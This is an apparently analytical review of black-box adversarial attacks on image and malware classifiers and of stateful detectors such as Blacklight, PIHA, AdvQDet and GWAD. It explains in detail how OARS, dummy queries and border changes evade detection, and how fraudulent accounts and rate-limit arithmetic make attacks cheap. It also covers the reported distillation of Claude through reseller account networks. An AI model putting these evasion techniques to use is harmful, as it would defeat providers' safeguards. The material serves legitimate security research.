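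The OARS version of Square Attack alters several squares per query instead of one. HopSkipJump uses binary search to find the decision boundary, so its last few queries are almost identical. OARS stops that search while the queries are still far enough apart to avoid rejection, which makes the boundary point less exact.

### Two more detectors

Besides Blacklight, Feng and colleagues attacked two other detectors that reject queries. One was *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023), which uses a perceptual hash. It smooths away fine detail, converts the image to a format that separates brightness from colour, and hashes the texture of small blocks of pixels. Like Blacklight, it compares each query with queries from all customers.

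*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector designed to protect a classifier that looks for malware on industrial devices. Feng and colleagues call the detector IIoT-SDA. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like pixels in a greyscale image, and uses a neural encoder to compare the grid with the 11 most similar earlier queries from the same account.

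### From 0% to 99%

Feng and colleagues modified six attacks and ran each on 100 samples per test, with up to 100,000 queries per sample. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to make the model predict a randomly chosen class, while the other three could cause any wrong prediction. The perturbation limit on images was 0.05, measured in the l-infinity norm for NES and Square Attack and in the normalized l2 norm for the others, as in the original tests of Blacklight. The table shows each attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and its average query count over successful attacks.

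| Attack | Standard | With blinding | Redrawing only | Full OARS | Queries, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 33% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 1% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

The standard and blinded attacks stopped at the first rejection, so their success rates partly reflect how soon the attacker gave up. Replacing rejected queries was alone enough to raise SurFree's success rate from 0% to 79%, with an average of only 48 queries. Blinding helped only Square Attack. Its successes took two queries on average, so they probably came from a lucky starting pattern and random rotation rather than from search.

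The three attacks that estimate gradients gained nothing from redrawing alone, because their usual noise is so small that a replacement query collides too. With tuning, NES succeeded on 99% of images, and Blacklight raised the number of queries it needed by only about 70%, from about 900 with no defense. In a larger test on 1,000 images, NES succeeded on 96%, and the other five attacks succeeded on between 83% and 99%.

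Against Blacklight, NES may have succeeded mainly because its search range was well chosen, with very little information from the rejections. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues had NES search for a noise level between 0.05 and 0.5. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang ran the OARS search for the Boundary Attack and found that noise of about 4 brightness steps, or 0.016, was enough to evade Blacklight. NES's minimum was about three times that, so its search probably went straight to the lower limit.

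Feng and colleagues' results were more mixed on larger images. These are the success rates and average query counts for full OARS:

| Attack | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet | IIoT-SDA, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% (10,551) | 92% (8,578) | 97% (3,924) |
| Square Attack | 84% (173) | 87% (203) | 100% (615) |
| HopSkipJump | 50% (27,620) | 91% (29,998) | 100% (985) |
| QEBA | 50% (37,924) | 96% (22,947) | 100% (675) |
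| SurFree | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) | 98% (455) |
| Boundary Attack | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) | 30% (398) |

At least one attack reached 99% success in every combination of detector and dataset, including a set of celebrity faces. But an attacker can't always use the best attack. If a service returns only labels and the attacker needs a particular class, the available attacks here are HopSkipJump and QEBA. On ImageNet, Blacklight stopped each of them on half the images. The Boundary Attack did worst, and more queries probably wouldn't have helped, because its successful runs used only a small part of the 100,000 queries allowed.

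IIoT-SDA was already vulnerable to standard attacks without OARS. *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* reports a detection rate of 93.1%, but in Feng and colleagues' test, the standard SurFree attack succeeded on 91% of samples and standard Square Attack on 57%. In these malware tests, NES and Square Attack could change every byte by up to a fifth of its range, which would normally stop a program from running. The results show that an attacker can get past the detector, but doing so with working malware is harder.

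### Trying to repair Blacklight

Making the detector stricter did not stop the attacks. Blacklight measures the distance between two fingerprints as the share of hashes that differ, and by default rejects a query at a distance below 0.5. Feng and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.7, so that 16 shared hashes out of 50 were enough for a rejection instead of 26. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, and every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images. They also found that the distances between the attackers' queries had grown along with the threshold. The attacks needed no redesign, because their search for a safe spacing ended at a higher value.

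Changing the window length or the rounding step didn't help either. All six attacks succeeded on at least 80% of images in every configuration, with the threshold reset each time to keep false positives at 0.2%. Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's hash with two established perceptual hashes. NES succeeded on 99% of images with PHash and 96% with Facebook's PDQ.

Combining Blacklight with PIHA produced the lowest success rates for some attacks, 63% for SurFree and 67% for HopSkipJump, but Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Two detectors act like one slightly stricter detector against an attacker using OARS, and they reject more legitimate queries than either one alone.

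A small test on text had a similar result. Blacklight reduced the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 100% to 0%. Feng and colleagues then tuned how many edits separated one query from the next, which raised it back to 78%. But their attack changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

### Secret designs and secret keys

Relying on a secret detector design to stop attackers who can work out how far apart to keep queries would be security by obscurity. It would go against Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should have to stay secret. A provider can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing a leaked design may take years. A design is also harder to keep secret, because employees leave and researchers publish.

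Some researchers have nevertheless recommended secrecy for this kind of software. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), which tests programs that scan people's devices for known images, cites earlier work concluding that perceptual hashing algorithms should remain secret. It also includes an attack on such hashes that uses NES and needs only the answers to its queries.

Keeping a defense's details secret makes some attacks harder. Lee, Fang and Chang's attack on Blacklight requires a rough idea of the rounding step and window length. The version of DPAttack that Blacklight never detected also relied on knowledge of Blacklight's published design. Liu and colleagues had randomized it to keep its queries from producing matching fingerprints. Nearly all the rival attacks in their test triggered the detector. OARS doesn't need this knowledge. For each attack and dataset, Feng and colleagues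 used the same settings against every detector.

Replacing Blacklight's secret salts after an OARS attack would achieve nothing, because the attacker never learned them. The attacker learned how far apart to space queries to avoid rejection, which depends on the threshold, the rounding step and the window length. A new salt moves the boundaries between brightness levels, but noise of a given size still crosses about as many of them as before. Blacklight seems to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, since its algorithm is public and its salts are easy to replace, but the provider can't freely change the three settings that determine the safe spacing without rejecting more honest customers.

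A safe spacing is also much easier to find than a cryptographic key. An almost correct guess at a key normally helps an attacker no more than a completely wrong one. But a similarity detector has to reject near-copies and accept unrelated images, so its rejections must become rarer somewhere between the two. An attacker can find that region with a few rounds of binary search. A secret key can hide how the detector will treat a particular pair of images, but not this general pattern.

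Lee, Fang and Chang tried to disturb the search by rounding some brightness values up at random for each query, so that the same image doesn't always produce the same windows. Their detector also uses a secret salt. The random rounding misled the attacker slightly. The OARS search for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 settled on noise of up to 13.7 brightness steps, compared with 14.9 under ordinary rounding, and this was too little to evade the detector reliably. An attacker could probably compensate by adding a small margin. The larger rounding step, 80 instead of Blacklight's 50, made much more difference, since noise of up to 6.5 brightness steps was enough against Blacklight.

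Lee, Fang and Chang tried two OARS attacks against their detector, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the same attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with them. Lee, Fang and Chang also used only 20 images per dataset. Their HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries even without a defense, so either it was far less efficient or it was set to reach smaller perturbations.

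### Hiding the rejection

A provider could also avoid telling the attacker that a query has been flagged. Delaying bans can make them less informative, but delay doesn't work for Blacklight, which rejects single queries. It would have to answer a flagged query before rejecting it, and the attacker would then already have the information.

Instead of rejecting flagged queries, a defense could answer them with a random label or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues considered this and found two problems. An attacker can study the answers and estimate which ones are random. Worse, a random label can be wrong, so someone who sends the same photograph twice could get a wrong answer the second time.

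Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest a better silent response in *AdvQDet*. Their detector finds the most similar earlier query and returns the answer the service gave to that one. An exact repeat then gets the same answer as before, and a slightly altered copy gives the attacker no new information. However, a false alarm can give an honest customer the answer to somebody else's picture.

Reusing answers makes a collision less obvious, but an attacker could still recognize one. If the service returns scores, two different images whose scores match to the last digit have almost certainly collided. The attacker can count these repeats instead of rejections and run the same binary search. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can send 20 noisy copies of an image at the decision boundary. The labels should be mixed if the service classifies each copy, so 20 identical labels suggest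 that they all came from one stored answer. The provider could alter the scores slightly to hide exact repeats, but the attacker would just need more queries.

Wang and colleagues also changed how their detector judges similarity. It uses the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They trained the encoder further to give similar results for altered versions of the same picture, including adversarial ones. This change seems to matter more than the silence. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, ran the OARS version of Square Attack against the detector with a limit of 700 queries, and it never succeeded. The detector missed only the first three queries, which the attack had used to tune its number of squares.

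OARS needs to space its queries far enough apart to avoid detection but close enough together to be useful. If a detector recognizes the same picture under any change within the perturbation budget, no such spacing exists, so OARS can't find one by learning from rejections. Other designers have moved away from comparing queries only in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), for example, links each query to its most similar predecessor and looks for signs of an attack in the resulting graph.

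The perturbation budget applies only to the finished adversarial example, so the attacker's queries can exceed it. Ali and colleagues kept the center of the target image and surrounded it with the border of a different photograph in every query, then restored the original border at the end. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, this fooled the model protected by Wang and colleagues' detector on 21% of images in one run and on 39% after nine restarts.

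## Detectors that look beyond similarity, and their false alarms

A detector that treats more pairs of queries as suspicious can catch more attacks, but it also flags more honest customers whose queries look alike. For example, a security camera may send a service thousands of stills of the same corridor, which look like an attacker's noisy copies of one photograph if the detector only compares images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out how much detection is possible at a given false positive rate. Other researchers have tried to improve this trade-off by using a better measure of similarity or by checking how the queries and their scores change over time.

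### A ceiling on detection

Hooda and colleagues begin with a toy detector for images that consist of a single number. It rounds each image to the nearest whole number and flags a query if an earlier one rounded to the same number. Each honest image varies around its own whole number, so a false alarm happens only when an image is far enough from that number to round to a different one. The attacker takes an honest image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β.

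The detector's best case is an image that lies exactly on a whole number, because the noise then has to move it by at least half a step. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a standard normal number is below z, and F for the false positive rate. Then

detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 · [1 − Φ(1 / 2β)] · (1 − F)

| Noise β | Ceiling at F = 0.1% | Ceiling at F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
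| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

Allowing a hundred times as many false alarms raises the upper limit by at most six percentage points here, while doubling the noise lowers it by about 25 to 30 points.

For larger images, the published formula is much weaker than it could be. An image of 3,072 numbers matches an earlier one only if every number stays in place, which noise of 0.5 makes practically impossible. But Hooda and colleagues calculate the chance that all 3,072 numbers move, instead of the chance that at least one does. The chance that all of them move is close to zero, so their ceiling on the chance of a match is close to 100%.

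Their second result covers any detector that turns images into lists of features and flags two queries whose features lie within a fixed threshold. It assumes that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves. Let M be the average distance between honest images and δ the attacker's noise. A low false positive rate limits the threshold, and the threshold limits how much noise the detector can catch:

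detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − F) )

This ceiling is also too high to matter in practice. Noise of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 photograph has a typical length of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.8, while two images with random brightness values would be about 23 apart. Real photographs are usually closer together than that, but M should still be several times the length of the noise. The formula therefore allows a detection rate of almost 100%, even with no false alarms. Blacklight and PIHA also violate the formula's assumption, because a tiny change to an image can change their hashes abruptly.

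The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images from each of two collections, using noisy copies of 100 images as attack queries. Any threshold that caught more of the noisy copies also flagged more benign images. Stronger noise made this trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

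Hooda and colleagues also confirmed that wide noise makes an attack less effective, because the gradients they estimated with it raised the classifier's loss less. (They also offer a proof of this, but it fails for very small noise, where their gradient estimate shrinks to nothing, although under the theorem it would keep its length.) A detector can therefore succeed without catching every query if it forces the attacker to use noise so wide that the attack stalls, and does so without flagging many honest customers. OARS worked because some noise was wide enough to evade Blacklight and PIHA but not wide enough to ruin the attack.

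### An encoder trained on adversarial images

Wang and colleagues tried to close that gap with AdvQDet, the detector that compares images with CLIP's encoder and answers a suspicious query with a stored answer. They left CLIP itself unchanged and trained only 20 extra inputs, called prompt tokens, which the encoder reads along with each image. For every training photograph, they made two altered copies and then an adversarial version of each copy. The training rewards the encoder for giving the two copies similar encodings, and likewise the two adversarial versions. For a pair of images i and j, the loss is

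−log [ exp(s(i, j) / T) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / T) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two encodings, T is a constant, and the sum runs over the images in the same training batch. The loss is small when two versions of a picture resemble each other more than they resemble anything else.

AdvQDet caught 97% of attacks within three queries, compared with 49% for Blacklight, in tests of seven ordinary attacks on five image datasets. Wang and colleagues then ran the OARS versions of six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None succeeded against AdvQDet, which detected them in about three queries on average. The same attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 37% to 100% of images.

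Wang and colleagues give no measured false positive rate, which matters because any detector can stop every attack if its threshold is loose enough. They argue that a strong encoder separates natural images well enough, and that returning a stored answer does an honest customer little harm. Neither argument works well for a security camera. If somebody walks into an empty corridor and the encoder's output barely changes, the service could return its stored answer for the empty corridor.

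Another weakness is that the encoder was trained to recognize a picture after small changes, but not after someone has surrounded it with parts of other pictures. Ali and colleagues' DazzlePatch attack exploits this by changing the borders around a picture, and it lowered the detection rates of several other detectors too.

As a remedy, Ali and colleagues propose that the service randomly crop each image and enlarge the crop to full size. This reduced attack success rates by up to 26.5%. Cropping can remove some of the changing border, which makes the queries look alike again. If the classifier also uses the crop, its answers become partly random, as they do with input noise.

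### The angle between one change and the next

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how far apart the queries are. Their detector, GWAD, subtracts each query from the next and measures the angle between successive changes:

δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

cosine = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ · ‖δᵢ‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. NES adds each draw of noise in one query and subtracts it in the next, which in a two-pixel image might look like this:

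| Noise in the query | Change from the previous query | Cosine with the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | – | – |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | – |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.71 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | −0.71 |

In a large image, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so NES produces a cosine of −0.71 nearly every time. HopSkipJump produces −0.5 for its independent noisy copies, and 1 or −1 while its binary search moves along a straight line. Queries from honest users give widely scattered values. Multiplying the noise by ten leaves all the angles unchanged, so spacing the queries further apart, as OARS does, doesn't help an attacker.

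GWAD sorts the last 256 cosines into a histogram, and a small neural network decides whether the histogram looks like an attack. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against it, and Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time. Against Blacklight, the same four attacks succeeded 75% to 98% of the time.

GWAD also raised fewer false alarms than Blacklight, although it did badly on film:

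| Honest queries | Blacklight | GWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 0% |
| Infrared surveillance images from the air | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Heads in consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

A fixed camera watching a corridor might cause even more false alarms than film. If nothing moves, the stills differ only in their random sensor noise, and the cosines should cluster around −0.5, as they do for HopSkipJump. Image compression and changes in the light would weaken this pattern, but the detector has no principled way to distinguish a sensor's random noise from an attacker's.

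An attacker can evade GWAD by sending unrelated images between the attack queries. GWAD's detection rate stayed at 100% with up to 1.5 of these dummies per attack query and fell to about 80% at two. When the attacker sent 100 dummies for every 10 attack queries, GWAD detected almost nothing. The dummies also increase the total number of queries an attack needs. For Sign-OPT, a hard-label attack, the average rose from 2,221 to 7,095 with 2.5 dummies per attack query.

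Park and colleagues responded with GWAD+, which reduces each image to a rough outline of its edges, compares it with the last 100 queries, and passes only queries that resemble an earlier one to GWAD. This brought detection back above 99%, even with ten dummies per attack query. The screening removed every dummy in their test, but an attacker could choose dummies that resemble each other, such as film frames, which would pass the screening and dilute the histogram as before.

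GWAD may also react too slowly to catch short attacks. DPAttack's median run of 39 queries would fill only about a seventh of the histogram. Park and colleagues measured detection at random points in sequences of 100,000 attack queries, so their results say little about detection within the first few dozen queries.

### Whether the scores drift

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a two-phase detector that Lee, Fang and Chang designed with surveillance cameras in mind. The first phase groups similar queries, using a secret salt and partly random rounding that make it harder to probe than Blacklight. Once a group has 15 queries, the second phase takes the class the model predicted for the first query and tracks that class's score across the group. In an attack, the score should drift as the image approaches the decision boundary. For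 camera stills, the designers expect it to vary at random.

They tell the two apart with the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones. For n scores, with rₖ for the correlation between scores k places apart, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Suppose a group has 15 scores and the test measures only the correlation between neighbouring scores. If that correlation is 0.7, Q is 8.9. Random scores would give a Q at least that high about 0.3% of the time. If the correlation is 0.2, Q is 0.7, which random scores would reach 39% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%.

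Lee, Fang and Chang tested a detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each dataset. Each sequence was 50 queries long. The harmless sequences consisted of unrelated photographs, noisy copies of one picture, or successive camera stills. The detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences on one dataset and 96 on the other.

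The perfect result looks partly lucky. A threshold of 2.5% should flag about five of the 200 sequences of similar images by chance, and zero false alarms in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Real cameras also run for much longer than 50 stills, and the detector tests a group again as it grows, so each camera creates many chances for a false alarm. The model's scores may not vary randomly either. As evening falls, its confidence might drop steadily, making its scores drift much as they do in an attack.

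The two OARS attacks that failed against this detector faced only its first phase. The ImageNet result is more informative than the CIFAR-10 result because on ImageNet the same attacks did succeed against Blacklight, on 35% and 55% of images.

The second phase can only cancel alarms, so it gives attackers a new way to escape. An attacker using NES needs 50 probes around the same image for each gradient estimate and can send them in random order. The probes' scores then have no trend over time, and a correlation appears only once the group spans several estimates. Lee, Fang and Chang didn't test such an attack.

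### How many alarms are real

In another test, the two-phase detector had a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, averaged over five attacks. The test counted single queries instead of whole sequences, and mixed the attacks with 5,000 photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The 6% is presumably the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged. Lee, Fang and Chang define it as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, but they can't have calculated that, because the detection rate and the false positive rate would then add up to 100%, and they don't.

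Suppose the same rate applied to whole sequences, and a service received a million legitimate sequences and 100 attacks. The detector would raise 60,000 false alarms. Even if it caught every attack, only 100 of its 60,100 alarms, about 0.2%, would be real.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
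| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

A higher detection rate can't improve these figures, since the detector already catches all 100 attacks. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, checking 60,000 would take 5,000 hours. Some customers would also trigger more alarms than others. Somebody who sends unrelated holiday photographs might never trigger one, while the owner of a security camera could trigger them every day.

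### Attackers and defenders that learn

The detectors described so far follow fixed rules, which an attacker can study. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) instead trained both attacker and defender with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. The attacker's program controls HopSkipJump's noise, number of noisy copies and step length. Against strong defenses, it can also transform the queries, for example by rotating them.

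The defender keeps a list of suspected attack queries and uses a neural encoder to compare each new query with the latest one on the list. If the distance between the two is within a threshold, which the defender's program sets separately for each query, the service returns the runner-up class instead of rejecting the query. The table shows HopSkipJump's success rate in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 queries and an l2 budget of 3.

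| Attacker | Defender | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 100% |
| ordinary | fixed distance | 7% |
| trained | fixed distance | 85% |
| ordinary | trained | 0% |
| trained against this defender | trained earlier, then frozen | 2% |
| still learning | still learning | 1% to 23% |

If Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had stopped at the 7% in the second row, the fixed defense would have looked strong. Their trained attacker also did better than OARS against Blacklight, succeeding 78% of the time compared with 50%, and it didn't need to know which queries Blacklight had rejected. But the limit of 5,000 queries applies to each test attack and doesn't include the queries the attacker used for practice. A real attacker would have to practise on the service itself, paying for each query, or on a good imitation.

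Training helped the defender mainly against the attacks used in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a defender against their own attacker, then tested it against the OARS version of HopSkipJump. The attack succeeded on 50% of images, no fewer than against Blacklight. Retraining the defender against OARS cut this to 5%, but a provider seldom knows which attack to train against.

The trained defenders lowered accuracy on legitimate queries by at most 0.3 percentage points. Those queries were ordinary test images with a little noise added, not long runs of nearly identical images. If a camera's images were close enough together to count as suspicious, the defender would return the second most likely label, with no sign that anything was wrong.

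## Rate limits, fees and banned accounts

A provider that can't stop an attack may still make it too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. It can limit queries per minute, charge for each one, make new accounts costly to open, or penalize customers who send forbidden content. Estimates of the time and money an attack then takes differ widely. For HopSkipJump against Blacklight, the time estimates range from under a minute to about three years. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about the attacker.

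### Limits per minute and fees per query

In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. In 2023, Feng and colleagues gave $1 to $1.50 per thousand as typical of Clarifai, Google and Microsoft. On Google's 2019 terms, three of the attacks described earlier would have cost this much:

| Attack | Median queries | Time at the limit | Fee |
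|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, any wrong class | 39 | 1 second | 6 cents |
| NES with all scores, chosen class | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $17 |
| NES with labels only, chosen class | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $4,050 |

A limit of 1,800 queries a minute may prevent a server from overloading, but it hardly delays an attacker. Stretching the 11,550-query attack over a month would require a limit of 385 queries a day, too few for a business that sorts thousands of photographs. An attacker with ten accounts could still work ten times as fast.

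Extra accounts don't reduce an attacker's fee per query unless new customers get some queries free. Clarifai's old allowance of 2,500 free predictions was worth $6 at Clarifai's prices, so each new account saved the attacker money.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates below are for attacks on small photographs. All five attacks are meant to make the model predict a chosen class, and they use only the labels it returns. The fees are based on a price of $1.50 per thousand queries.

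| Detector | How the attacker deals with it | Accounts | Queries | Waiting | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector, remembers 100 hours | waits for it to forget | 1 | 13,400 | 404 days | $20 |
| 2019 detector, remembers 10,000 queries | sends unrelated images | 1 | 970,000 | none | $1,455 |
| 2019 detector, bans accounts | opens new accounts | 97 | 13,400 | none | $20 plus accounts |
| Blacklight, cleared daily | waits after each rejection | 1 | 1,125 | 1,092 days | $1.69 |
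| Blacklight | spaces queries further apart (OARS) | 1 | 1,615 | none | $2.42 |

Chen and colleagues worked out the first two estimates for an attacker who has a single account and can't afford to lose it. They assumed that this attacker knows in advance which queries the detector will flag, and can stop just before each one. Their best blinded attack triggered 97 detections, so the attacker has to stop 97 times. If the detector keeps each query for 100 hours, the waiting adds up to

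97 × 100 hours = 9,700 hours

or about 404 days. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images at each stop. That takes

97 × 10,000 = 970,000 queries

which Chen and colleagues price at about $1,500, compared with $20 on an undefended model. At the 2019 rate limit, sending them all would take nine hours.

This protection would cost the provider very little. A customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours straight would fill 5.5 gigabytes of storage, which cost 14 cents a month.

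But pushing out the old queries costs $15 each time, so an attacker who can open a new account for less will do that instead. An attacker with many images to alter doesn't need the unrelated images either. The blinded attack makes about 138 queries between detections, so an attacker who rotates among 75 images can use the queries for each image to push out those for the others. The fee per image then falls back to $20.

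Better attacks also lower both estimates. In Feng and colleagues' tests, which used a looser perturbation budget, HopSkipJump would have triggered about 20 detections. The same arithmetic then gives 83 days of waiting, or 200,000 queries for $300.

For Blacklight, where opening more accounts doesn't help, Li and colleagues estimated only how long an attacker would have to wait for the provider to clear the store after each rejection. The shortest wait was three years, for HopSkipJump. ECO would take 14 years and the label-only version of NES would take 180 years.

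The wait is so long because an ordinary HopSkipJump attack sends queries so similar to each other that Blacklight rejects almost all of them. The OARS version succeeded on 82% of images. It needs more queries, an average of 1,615 instead of 1,125, but could send them in 54 seconds at Google's old rate limit. The three-year estimate therefore assumes an attacker who knows when the provider clears the store but keeps sending queries that Blacklight will almost certainly reject.

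Feng and colleagues estimate that an attack using OARS costs $1 to $18 more than attacking an undefended model. The $18 is for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where a successful attack took 27,620 queries and would cost about $41 in total at $1.50 per thousand. That total excludes failed attempts. The attack succeeded on half the images, so if each failed attempt used all of its 100,000 queries, the attacker would pay about $191 per adversarial example, or less if they gave up sooner.

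### What another account costs

How well the 2019 detector deters attackers depends mostly on the price of an account. Chen and colleagues assume that each account costs the attacker something. Li and colleagues assume that attackers already control many accounts, and cite studies showing that such Sybil accounts are common in online attacks. Feng and colleagues say that Sybil accounts make the detector trivial to break. None of the three gives a price. 97 accounts would cost about $10 at 10 cents each, or $4,850 at $50 each.

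A case from 2026 suggests that a well-funded organization can get thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its operators replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the companies' queries with unrelated requests from other customers.

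The companies allegedly wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is different from making a model misclassify an input. Someone copying a model wants many varied answers, so they don't need to send hundreds of nearly identical images. A company training a language model can also spend far more than most people would to get one picture past a filter.

These are Anthropic's own claims, and it used them to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them the same day, as allegations by the company. Anthropic doesn't say what the accounts cost, but if its figures are roughly right, needing 97 accounts wouldn't stop an attacker with that much money.

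Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. A provider that can link accounts by these signs might make extra accounts less useful by treating them all as one customer, with one rate limit and one store of past queries. Anthropic says it has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it describes as the most common routes for fraud.

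### Queries that bring a penalty

So far, every query has cost the same. But many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or nudity, and their providers may punish customers who send it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attackers should mainly try to avoid this penalty. They call a query flagged if the classifier itself puts it in a forbidden class, whether or not the service has a detector for suspicious sequences. The cost of an attack is then

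cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

An attacker trying to get a forbidden image past the filter normally triggers many penalties. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original image's class as forbidden. These are the median numbers of queries needed to reach a typical l2 distance of 10 or l-infinity distance of 8/255 (about 0.03). OPT is an older hard-label attack that measures the distance to the decision boundary in many random directions.

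| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Most of HopSkipJump's queries are slightly altered copies of an image at the decision boundary, and about half of these fall on the forbidden side. Attacks that use scores usually have a larger share of their queries flagged, because they start from the forbidden image itself and the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

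### Trading many queries for few penalties

Debenedetti and colleagues used an old puzzle to reduce the number of flagged queries. Someone with one egg wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which they can drop the egg without breaking it. They have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With more eggs they can skip floors, because breaking one doesn't end the search.

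A flagged query can get an attacker's account banned, so the attacker has reason to limit flagged queries as well as total queries. Suppose the attacker divides the line between an allowed image and a forbidden one into 1,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, but the filter flags about half of them. Moving one step at a time from the allowed image takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The attacker can compromise by moving 32 steps at a time until the filter flags a query, then going back to the last allowed point and continuing in single steps. This takes at most 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

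The cheapest search depends on the penalty. The table uses a basic cost of $1.50 per thousand queries, the largest number of queries each line search can take, and three invented penalties:

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost at 1 cent per flag | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | $0.07 | $5.02 | $50.02 |
| Large steps, then single steps | 63 | 2 | $0.11 | $2.09 | $20.09 |
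| Single steps only | 1,000 | 1 | $1.51 | $2.50 | $11.50 |

RayS needs only a rough distance to decide whether a new direction is better, so it can sometimes stop a search before any query is flagged. Stopping early and searching in single steps cut flagged queries from 244 to about 103 but raised allowed ones from 84 to about 290. Searching first in large steps and then in small ones used fewer queries of both kinds than the original attack.

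The trade is much worse for HopSkipJump, because some of the queries it makes around the boundary inevitably land on the forbidden side. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these queries with OPT's distance measurements, each of which a line search can make with one flagged query. This cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised allowed ones to 1.1 million from about 800. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the attacker would pay $1,700 to avoid about 340 flagged queries, which is worthwhile only if each flagged query costs more than $5 in penalties. If a provider closed an account after seven flagged queries, an account would have to cost at least $35 for the attacker to benefit.

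### Seven violations per account

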